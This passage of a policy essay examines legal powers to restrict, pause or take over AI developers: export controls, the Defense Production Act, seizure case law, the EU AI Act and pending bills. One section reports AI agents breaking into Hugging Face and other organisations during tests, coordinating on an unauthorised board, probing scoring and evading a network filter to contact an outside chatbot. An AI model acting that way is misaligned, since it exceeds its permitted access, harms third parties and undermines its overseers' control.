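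The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government's treatment of Anthropic gave OpenAI an obvious reason to agree. Such a request can reduce a danger without a fight, but because there is no formal order, the developer has nothing to appeal against and the public cannot see the reasons. Officials could also use such requests to delay a model they disliked for political reasons.

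### Nexperia

The Dutch government acted against Nexperia, a profitable chip maker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, because it feared that production and technology would move abroad. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, became the first minister to use a 1952 law. His order left the managers in charge and let production continue, but for up to a year he could block or reverse decisions that would harm the company or Europe's chip supply.

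The next day the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that deals with how companies are run, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Senior executives had complained that he had made Nexperia order up to $200 million of silicon wafers from another company he controlled, when it needed only $70–80 million worth. The court then appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

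China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers ran short of them, and Honda cut production. Karremans suspended his order after 50 days, but the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

The minister probably did slow the transfer of technology, but he could not maintain his order under pressure from China. The court's measures lasted longer because they rested on evidence about how one manager had run the company. Dutch prosecutors can also ask the Enterprise Chamber for an inquiry in the public interest. US law has no close equivalent, since Delaware judges appoint a custodian for a solvent company mainly when its directors or shareholders are deadlocked. A court like the Dutch one could remove an AI executive who had hidden a dangerous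 model and still let the owners keep the company.

### Pauses that the companies chose

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting website Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought most of them were trying to find out how the test was scored.

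For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got round a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It promised to resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

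In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses dealt with proven failures, and the companies knew their own systems well enough to stop only the training runs that had gone wrong. But each company decided how much to pause and when its repairs were good enough, and no US agency is known to have ordered either to stop. Competition also makes promises to pause less reliable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing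 development* (2026).

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a law written for this problem, the Artificial Intelligence Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. If a test gives the Commission a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole EU, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's courts. The Commission does not appear to have made any developer withdraw a model yet.

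A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's 2025 sales, a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million, which the company now earns in less than a day. A fine based on its 2026 sales could be roughly ten times as large. The threat of losing European customers would probably matter more than the fine.

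The Commission's power to keep a dangerous model off the market also applies only in Europe, so the developer could go on selling it elsewhere. The Commission would have little power over a model that a US company used only in its own laboratories, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What a fair trigger would require

A trigger should depend on what a developer's systems did or how well the developer protected them. A break-in at an outside company is a good example because the victim can confirm it and the developer's records should show which agents took part. The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons for the designation. A rule that excluded a company's opinions and its conduct in contract talks would have removed much of the case for that designation. The July break-in would still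 have counted under such a rule.

Every developer should also face the same test. Anthropic argued in June that if a narrow way around a model's filters justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. The company had an interest in saying so, but officials could have checked the claim by trying the same method on rival models before withdrawing Fable. If those models had given equally dangerous answers, a rule for all developers would have made more sense than an order against one.

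The official who judges the danger should not be negotiating with the company over something else. The Pentagon's rules assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating Anthropic's contract, wrote it instead.

Giving notice is harder, because an official who suspects that a model is helping hackers may not be able to wait. Lin accepted that the government can act first in a real emergency. Otherwise it must show the company its unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. Congress could follow the example of temporary bank orders and let officials restrict a model immediately for ten days, and extend the restriction only if they hand over their evidence and a judge agrees. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June order in court or lift it eight days earlier than it did.

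Officials should also have to explain why a milder step would not be enough. Section 3252 already requires this, but Lin found no discussion of alternatives in the Pentagon's records. The Fable dispute ended with extra filters on hacking requests, which are much narrower than an order that took the model away from every customer. If officials had started with the filters, hospitals and businesses might have kept their service.

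A strict trigger that imposed a long shutdown after every reported incident would give developers a reason to hide incidents. Instead, a developer that promptly reported a break-in could face a short pause and an outside inspection, while one that hid it could be placed under a conservator, just as regulators can seize a bank for hiding its records.

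## Which emergency powers could be improvised, and would they survive in court?

Until Congress passes a law for AI developers, officials facing a sudden failure would have to stretch statutes written for other purposes, as they did in 2008. Some provide money, others let officials control what a factory makes or whom it serves, and the rest only let them forbid something. None gives officials a conservator's general control of a company.

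### Where the money could come from

The Fed can still lend in emergencies under section 13(3), but it can no longer use that power to rescue a single firm. Its 2015 rule requires a lending programme to be open to at least five borrowers and excludes any programme designed to help particular companies avoid bankruptcy. The Fed also cannot lend to an insolvent borrower, which under the rule includes a company that has generally not paid its undisputed debts during the previous 90 days. A developer might pass that test if it asked for help before missing a payment, but fail it a few weeks later.

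Within those limits the Fed can act quickly. On Sunday 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it announced a programme that lent to any eligible bank against government bonds at full face value. An AI version could lend to any data-centre company against the rent its customers owed. More than five companies would qualify, but a programme that opened on the weekend when one developer ran out of money would look designed to save that developer. The collateral would also be poor, because the customers might never pay. Google and Amazon could repay the Fed even if their customers defaulted, but they would not need the loan.

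The Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to steady the dollar, is also available. With the president's approval, the Treasury secretary can use it to deal in gold, foreign currencies and "other instruments of credit and securities". In September 2008 the Treasury pledged up to $50 billion from the fund to guarantee money market funds. Two weeks later Congress banned any repeat of that guarantee, but the ban applies only to money market funds.

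The words "credit and securities" in the Exchange Stabilization Fund's statute seem broad enough to cover a developer's bonds. But the statute ties the fund to stable exchange rates, so officials would have to argue that the developer's failure would make foreigners sell dollars. That argument would be weak for one company and stronger in a general crash of AI shares. In October 2025 the Treasury used the fund to support a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina, an amount that would pay Anthropic's computing bills for just over three months.

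The 2008 rescue law, TARP, no longer allows new spending, and a replacement would meet opposition in both parties. In October 2026, leading House Democrats drafted a resolution urging Congress to refuse extra money to companies facing collapse from AI losses, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. On the right, the podcast host Daniel Horowitz argued that lenders and investors should bear the losses.

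### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 provides some money and some control, but it may soon lapse. On 2 September, President Trump signed an extension (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*), which keeps most of the act in force only until 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The act also lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

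Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president make companies accept certain orders and fill them first. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could argue that it covers computers running a model that hospitals need.

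The closest precedent is from January 2001, when the utility Pacific Gas and Electric was running out of money and gas companies threatened to stop supplying it. The energy secretary ordered them to keep selling, partly under the Defense Production Act. The orders ended in early February, and the utility went bankrupt in April. The act has a special clause for energy supplies, so a court might not let officials do the same with computing.

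Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject a priority order if the buyer cannot meet its usual payment terms, so the government would probably have to pay the cloud company if the AI developer could not. The act also excludes employment contracts, so officials could not use it to keep engineers from leaving.

If the act lapsed, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, but they could arguably still place orders under existing ones. An agency that had signed such a contract with a cloud company before the crisis would therefore be better placed than one that had not.

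Title III provides money through loans, loan guarantees and purchases. Congress set aside $1 billion for it in 2025, available until 30 September 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has assigned up to $592 million to coal plants, a coal terminal, a gas pipeline and power lines. The remaining $408 million would pay for two days of Anthropic's computing.

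The president must personally determine that a purchase is needed, and purchases above $50 million for one shortage require an act of Congress. He can waive some of these conditions, and Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarises a decision in which he did so for oil production. A waiver would remove the legal obstacle but would not provide money.

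Loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act could bring in private money, but Congress has restricted their use for failing companies since the Penn Central railroad collapsed in 1970. The Nixon administration planned to guarantee $200 million of loans to the railroad under the act, but dropped the plan when leaders in Congress objected. Penn Central filed for bankruptcy two days later. To use a guarantee mainly to prevent a bankruptcy, the president must now certify that the failure would seriously harm defence production, and must give Congress ten days' notice.

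The act also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate under government supervision with some protection from competition law. Cloud companies could use one to divide up a failed developer's customers. The power to make these agreements is one of the few parts of the act with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). But an agreement takes a long time to set up. When Trump authorised them for weapons makers in June 2026, the responsible Pentagon official had been working on one since about September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

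### Laws for seizing factories

The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. An older seizure clause is still in force in the Selective Service Act, the law on military conscription. Under 50 U.S.C. 3816, the president can order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses the order or fails to deliver on time, the government can take over the plant and run it to make those goods.

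This clause fits an AI developer badly. Millions of civilians use the same models as the armed forces, and a court might not accept that a model is an "article" that a plant produces. The developer would also have to fail to fill a valid order first, and asking the Treasury for help is not such a failure. Even if officials met every condition, they could run the plant only to produce what the government had ordered, so they could not use the clause to shut down a dangerous model.

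A similar power in title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces, lets the president order necessary supplies and take over a plant whose owner refuses. It applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent", and it is unsettled whether a conflict would count if Congress had not formally declared war. The law also concerns the manufacture of military supplies.

### Powers that only forbid

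The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is still in force. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes mainly from abroad, he can block transactions in property in which a foreign person has an interest. He could use the act to stop a bankrupt developer from selling its weights to a hostile government's company. But he could not use it to make anyone pay for guards, and a developer's cash shortage is not a foreign threat.

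Officials might point to the foreign funds that own shares in AI developers, but using a small foreign stake to freeze an American company would require a very broad reading of the act. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a developer that wanted to publish its weights could claim that exemption. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, are better suited to stopping a transfer abroad but, like the act, provide no money.

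### What the courts have allowed

The leading case on emergency seizures is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a steelworkers' strike to cut off weapons production, and on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. A federal judge ruled against the seizure three weeks later, and on 2 June the Supreme Court agreed, six to three.

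At the time, the Selective Service clause and the requisition title of the Defense Production Act both allowed seizures. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either, and called the Defense Production Act procedure "much too cumbersome". Truman relied instead on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The majority held that these did not allow him to take private property without authority from Congress.

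Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has not addressed it, and weakest when he acts against what Congress has decided. The government's lawyers would want to place a government takeover of an AI developer in the uncertain category, because Congress has never rejected one. Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, thought that a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure. The theft of model weights that could help someone attack a power grid might be such an emergency.

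The developer's lawyers would argue that Congress let the requisition power expire and that its 2010 takeover law covered only financial companies. If the government took over the company for a long period for financial reasons, they would probably have the better argument. The government would have a better chance if it held the model weights for a few days to counter a specific threat. That would also be all it needed while it asked Congress for a law.

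The Supreme Court applied similar limits to a statute in February 2026, when it held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 emergency powers act did not let the president impose tariffs. The act allows him to "regulate" imports, but the majority did not accept that this included taxing them. Officials should expect the same close reading if they claim that a power to buy supplies or securities lets them run an AI company.

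Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, but the first emergency tariffs lasted about a year and raised well over $100 billion. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but left them in force during the appeals. An importer can get a refund, but a court could not restore a model that officials had deleted, or easily undo the sale of a company whose staff had left. Reversible measures are therefore easier to defend in court, and safer if officials turn out to be wrong.

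### Paying for what the government takes

Even if a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so model weights probably can be too. A temporary takeover also counts as a taking. The government seized a coal mine during the Second World War to avert a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) it had to repay the owner for losses caused by the government's management.

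Judges usually won't block an authorised seizure over compensation if the owner can sue for it afterwards. The dispute is then about how much the government owes. If officials withdrew a model that earned $300 million a month after costs and returned it after two months, the developer could claim about $600 million. If they guarded the weights but let the company keep selling filtered access, its loss would be close to zero. Owners of a company on the edge of bankruptcy may also struggle to prove a loss, as AIG's shareholders found in *Starr*.

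The government does not always have to pay for destroying something dangerous. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused full compensation to oil companies after the US Army blew up their Manila depots to keep Japanese troops from capturing them. An official who deleted a model's weights while thieves were copying them could rely on that case. The argument would be much weaker if theft were only a future possibility.

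Congress's control of spending also limits what officials can improvise. Under the Antideficiency Act, they generally cannot commit money that Congress has not provided. The temporary budget in force until 11 December stops agencies from using its money to start activities that had no funding the year before. Guarding a private company's model weights would probably be one of those activities.

Judgments for compensation come out of a permanent fund, so a president could seize a company and leave taxpayers with a debt that Congress never approved. Justice William O. Douglas raised this problem in the steel case and concluded that only the branch that can pay for a seizure can authorise one.

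### Speech

The strength of a free-speech claim would depend on what officials ordered the developer to do. An order to lock a server room has little to do with speech, whereas an order to change how a model discusses an election would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. A ban on publishing weights falls in between, because courts have not decided whether weights, the numbers that make up a model, are speech.

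Threats can also be unlawful. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials cannot use their power over one company to punish or suppress another's speech. A Treasury secretary who told cloud companies to drop a developer because of its public criticism would risk a similar ruling. Judge Lin had already ruled against the Pentagon for retaliating against Anthropic.

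### Regulation by deal

Officials in 2008 avoided most of these problems by getting companies to agree. In *Regulation by Deal* (2009), the legal scholars Steven Davidoff and David Zaring describe how officials negotiated with one firm at a time instead of issuing rules or orders. A firm that signed a contract gave the government rights that the government could not have taken under any statute. Officials still looked for laws to support their side of each deal, but they read those laws as broadly as they could.

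They took a legal risk, but few people were in a position to challenge them. One lawyer advising the New York Fed on AIG wrote that the government was "on thin ice" and asked who would challenge it. The boards had accepted the terms to avoid bankruptcy, and suing might have cost them the rescue money. Creditors were better off with the rescues. Shareholders usually could not sue over a decision that belonged to the board, and taxpayers generally lack standing, meaning that courts will not hear their complaints about federal spending that affects everyone alike.

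Even those who had clearly lost money could lack standing to challenge a rescue. In 2009, three Indiana pension and state funds that had lent to Chrysler argued that the Treasury could not spend TARP money on carmakers. A federal appeals court held that they had no standing because their loss would have been the same whoever financed the sale. The Supreme Court refused to delay the sale and later vacated the ruling because the case was moot, and no court settled whether the spending was lawful.

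The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders discussed using the same method on Nvidia, with the Defense Production Act as a means of pressing its board to reinstate Jensen Huang (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). One official said that the law could force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened". The act gives nobody the power to choose a chief executive, but a board might give way to avoid losing profitable customers.

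Deals are fast, and companies are more likely to cooperate with terms they helped to write. But deals give outsiders little idea of what the government will do next. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last* quotes Trump's answer when asked how he decides when to intervene in a company: "It's touch. It's feel." The article argues that bosses who expect such rescues have a reason to make themselves indispensable.

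A deal also binds only those who sign it. A developer's board can let government guards into the building, but it cannot guarantee that a cloud company will wait for payment or that engineers will stay. Officials would need separate agreements with the cloud company and the engineers.

### One weekend

Suppose a developer about the size of Anthropic tells the Treasury on Friday morning that it must pay its cloud providers $1.5 billion on Monday but has only $300 million. Its security staff expect to lose their jobs, so by Monday there may be nobody guarding a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

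Officials should secure the model weights first. On Friday evening the board could sign a custody agreement that lets government security staff enter the building, control access to the model and wipe spare copies in front of witnesses. The company would still own the weights. Because it would have consented, officials would not need a seizure law, but they would need staff and money they could lawfully use.

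The next problem is the bill, but the developer would not have to pay all of it right away. Most of the $1.5 billion is for training and research. At Anthropic's scale, running the existing models for customers costs about $200 million a week, which the developer could pay from its cash while customers kept paying. It would have to stop training and get the cloud companies to wait for the remaining $1.3 billion.

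The following could be ready to sign by Sunday night:

| Measure | Who signs | Legal basis | Likely first objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | The developer's board and the energy secretary, whose department runs secure laboratories | The company's consent | Creditors argue that the board gave away control of the main asset |
| Up to $50 million for guards | The president | Defense Production Act, Title III | Guarding a model is not a shortage of industrial capacity |
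| A ban on sending the weights abroad | The commerce secretary | Export controls | The ban shuts out foreign employees who help to protect the model |
| A 30-day delay on unpaid bills | The developer and each cloud company | Ordinary contracts | A cloud company's own lenders refuse to allow it |
| An order to keep the service's computers running | The commerce secretary | Defense Production Act, Title I | A cloud company says the order has nothing to do with defence |
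| A bankruptcy petition, held in reserve | The developer's board | Chapter 11 | Creditors dispute the plan for spending cash |

At the yearly budget suggested earlier for a closed unit, $50 million would pay for about 100 days of guarding. The export order should exempt the foreign engineers the guards need. The cloud companies should sign separate agreements, because a joint agreement between competitors could break competition law and there would be no time to set up a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

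Most cloud companies would have good reason to wait, because they would be among the largest creditors in a bankruptcy and some also own shares in the developer. If one refused, the Commerce Department could order it to keep the service running, with the developer paying in advance for service under the order. The act protects a company that obeys such an order from claims by other customers, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the talks collapsed, the developer's board could file for bankruptcy before the bill fell due, and the automatic stay would generally stop suppliers from cutting off the developer over old debts.

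The Fed could not lend to this one developer, a Defense Production Act guarantee would come too late because it requires ten days' notice to Congress, and nobody could force the engineers to stay. The Treasury could try a $1.3 billion loan from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Perhaps nobody would have standing to challenge the loan, but the legal argument for it would be weaker than for any other step taken that weekend. Because most suppliers would be waiting for their money, officials would have little reason to take that risk.

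The date could matter as much as the law. If the Friday were 11 December 2026 and Congress had not acted, the president and the commerce secretary would have to sign their Defense Production Act measures by the end of that day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes that government funding also runs out that day, so some of the officials needed over the weekend might be furloughed.

A reluctant cloud company would probably be the first to challenge its order, because it would have lost something without its consent. Its lawyers could be in court on Monday, arguing that a service for the general public is not national defence and that the government must pay for any use of the company's machines. A judge might let the order stand for a few days if hospitals depended on the service, especially if the developer was paying for the computing it used.

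If every supplier agreed, the first challenge might come months later in a bankruptcy court. Creditors could argue that the custody agreement had reduced the price of the weights by limiting who could buy them. The government's best answer would be that it had protected the weights when the company no longer could, and that a stolen model would have been worth much less.

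## Should the powers be written into law before a crisis?

The weekend plan above depends on the company, its suppliers and its engineers all agreeing to help. If Congress passed a law in advance, officials could secure a developer's weights and then sell or close the company without everyone's consent. But lenders might become careless if they expected a rescue, and a government could use the same law to seize a model it wanted.

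### Did officials lack the power to save Lehman?

The case for acting early rests partly on Lehman's failure. Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, have all said they had no lawful way to save the firm, because it lacked good collateral for a loan and no agency could take over a securities firm the way the FDIC takes over a bank.

In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), Johns Hopkins economist Laurence Ball disputes the claim that the Fed lacked the legal authority to rescue Lehman. He estimates that a Fed loan of about $84 billion could have kept the firm open, and that Lehman had more than enough collateral to cover it. He found no sign that officials worked out what the collateral was worth before they let the firm fail. Section 13(3) also left the New York Fed to judge whether the security for a loan was satisfactory. Ball believes that Treasury Secretary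 Henry Paulson, rather than the Fed, decided to let Lehman fail, partly because he feared the political reaction to another bailout.

Defenders of the decision answer that Lehman's property assets were worth far less than it claimed, so a loan would only have paid off the lenders who withdrew first. William Cline and Joseph Gagnon of the Peterson Institute, an economic research group, concluded in 2013 that the firm was insolvent. Lehman's bondholders eventually recovered less than half of their money, but this does not prove that the firm was insolvent beforehand, because the bankruptcy destroyed some of its value.

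Ball has strong evidence that officials did not check the collateral, but it is harder to know whether the Fed would have got its money back. The dispute is about a loan, and neither side has identified a lawful way to wind Lehman down outside an ordinary bankruptcy. A wind-down law would therefore have given officials another choice. If Ball is right about Paulson's motives, though, officials might still have been too afraid of the politics to use it.

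Improvised rescues also treated firms and their creditors unequally. In *Starr*, Judge Wheeler wrote that treating AIG more harshly than other rescued firms had no legitimate purpose. Banks that had bought protection from AIG on $62 billion of mortgage securities received full value, while Lehman's creditors waited years for part of their money. A law passed in advance could set the order in which losses fall for every company.

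### Cheaper borrowing for the biggest banks

The main economic objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge less interest and check the borrower less carefully. A company that borrows $100 billion at 6% instead of 7% saves $1 billion a year, and the taxpayers who carry the risk receive nothing for it.

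In 2014, the Government Accountability Office used 42 statistical models to test whether larger US banks could issue bonds more cheaply than smaller ones of similar risk. In all 42, larger banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they paid more in 2011 to 2013. The GAO warned that the advantage could return in another crisis. The International Monetary Fund used different methods that year and estimated the benefit to the largest US banks at $15–70 billion a year in 2011 and 2012.

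In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, the economists Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu found evidence that investors thought bailouts of the largest US banks much less likely after Lehman failed, and charged those banks more to borrow at a given level of risk. Laws such as Title II, which make creditors bear losses, may partly explain the change, but regulators also made banks hold more capital, and the effects are hard to separate. Investors still have reason to expect help, since officials protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, including those above the insurance limit.

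Lenders to AI companies do not seem to be counting on a rescue. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt recently reached $13.14 a year per $100, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. That cost would be much lower if investors were confident that the government would step in. Horowitz also cites the IMF's count of 14 circular deals, which involved about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt. The more suppliers, lenders and customers depend on each other, the harder it would be for a government to let one of them fail.

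### What the rescues earned and lost

The government made money on several rescues, including those of AIG and Citigroup. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew about $191 billion from the Treasury and paid it about $301 billion. The government lost money on the carmakers' rescues. The Congressional Budget Office put the net cost of TARP at about $31 billion, including grants to help homeowners.

The amount a government gets back is a poor measure of what a rescue cost, because it ignores the risk that the government could have got back less. Suppose a government lends $10 billion to a company that has an 80% chance of repaying $11 billion and a 20% chance of repaying only $2 billion. On average it will get back $9.2 billion, so making the loan costs it $800 million, even if it later reports a $1 billion profit. Deborah Lucas, an MIT economist, counted risk this way and estimated in 2019 that the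 crisis rescues cost about $498 billion.

### The argument over an AI bailout

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started the public debate on 5 November 2025, when she said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance AI computing. The GAO had looked for the same advantage in banks. Within hours, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that the country had at least five major developers, so if one failed, others would replace it.

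Altman then said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that the loan guarantees discussed were for chip factories. This did not reassure critics. Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says ‘We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout’ of AI Industry* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren told Sacks in a letter that she was concerned the administration would rescue executives and shareholders at taxpayers' expense.

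A year later the government was still playing down the danger. In October, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had dismissed the idea of "systemic" risk from the AI boom. Campaigners drew the opposite conclusion from the November sell-off. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, urged Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). It wants the answer to be "not one dollar more", according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*.

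Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. A draft resolution from House Democrats would put members on record against a rescue. It opposes "exceptional regulatory support" as well as money, and calls for help to go to harmed Americans instead. Common Dreams reported that the resolution's sponsor, Greg Casar, wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won.

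The resolution would not bind anyone, and promises to refuse a rescue have a poor record. In 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue, then passed a revised version four days later. Officials could keep such a promise more easily if they had a way to let a developer fail without cutting off service to hospitals or leaving the model weights unguarded. Opponents of bailouts therefore also have a reason to support a wind-down law, as long as it does not protect shareholders and lenders.

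Some government help may not look like a bailout. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash or guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or protection from competition. They class the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as covert. It requires utilities to obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that data centres will repay the cost of new power lines, but does not require payment in advance. If a data-centre company failed, households might pay for the lines through their electricity bills.

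Congress sent that bill to the president on 1 December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Most of it changes environmental reviews for many kinds of project, and it would not pay a developer's computing bills, so calling it a bailout is a stretch. But the point about electricity costs is sound and would be easy to miss in a debate limited to loans and guarantees.

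### A power that a government could misuse

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer objects to government control as well as to its cost. He opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed, and that freedom of speech would suffer. He would rely on general regulation or broad taxes instead.

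Thierer's argument is strongest against permanent ownership of healthy companies. A six-month takeover of a developer that could no longer guard its models would interfere much less with competition. But takeovers meant to be temporary can last for many years, as with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Misuse is a more serious concern. If Congress had passed a broad conservatorship law before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials might have replaced the company's directors and removed Claude's restrictions themselves. They could have justified this by calling the company's refusal to lift them a danger to national security.

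The government has involved itself in AI companies without such a law. In November, Bessent said on television that Nvidia should look outside the company for a chief executive, while Trump wanted Jensen Huang back. In CBS News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Bessent also said that Nvidia had not yet given the administration the answers it wanted about possible illegal sales. No statute set out what officials could ask of Nvidia's board, so the company could not appeal against the pressure. A precise law could limit officials' freedom to apply such pressure, because a president who went beyond it would be in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three positions.

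*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, suggests a middle course in which governments start now to build the ability to regulate advanced AI but avoid heavy regulation until the need is clear. Its recommendations include reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing and standards for securing model weights. These steps would place little burden on developers and would be useful whether or not Congress ever allowed a takeover.

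They also recommend legal definitions that officials can update quickly. That would help with information rules, since the technology changes fast, but would be risky in a takeover law. The grounds for seizing a company should be much harder to stretch than the words "otherwise manipulate" were in Anthropic's case.

### The bills in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the energy secretary draw up options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence". The term refers to AI that matches or exceeds people in most fields and might escape their control. The bill would also set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part before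 releasing them, and hand over code, training data and weights on request.

The bill asks only for proposals, so it would not let anyone nationalise a company. Its power to demand model weights is more immediate. A government copy could help officials keep a failed developer's service running, but it would also give them the model and create another target for thieves. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The minimum fine of $1 million a day is about half a percent of Anthropic's daily sales.

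The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. A draft Senate bill from Marsha Blackburn contains an evaluation programme with the same name.

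The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte, sets out more detailed emergency powers. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

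An order would work in two stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days.
2. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time.

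The secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The main weakness is that no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If an order covered all of Anthropic's models, the company could lose about $8 billion in sales in 45 days. The June order against Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, so a similar one could end before any court considered whether the evidence supported it.

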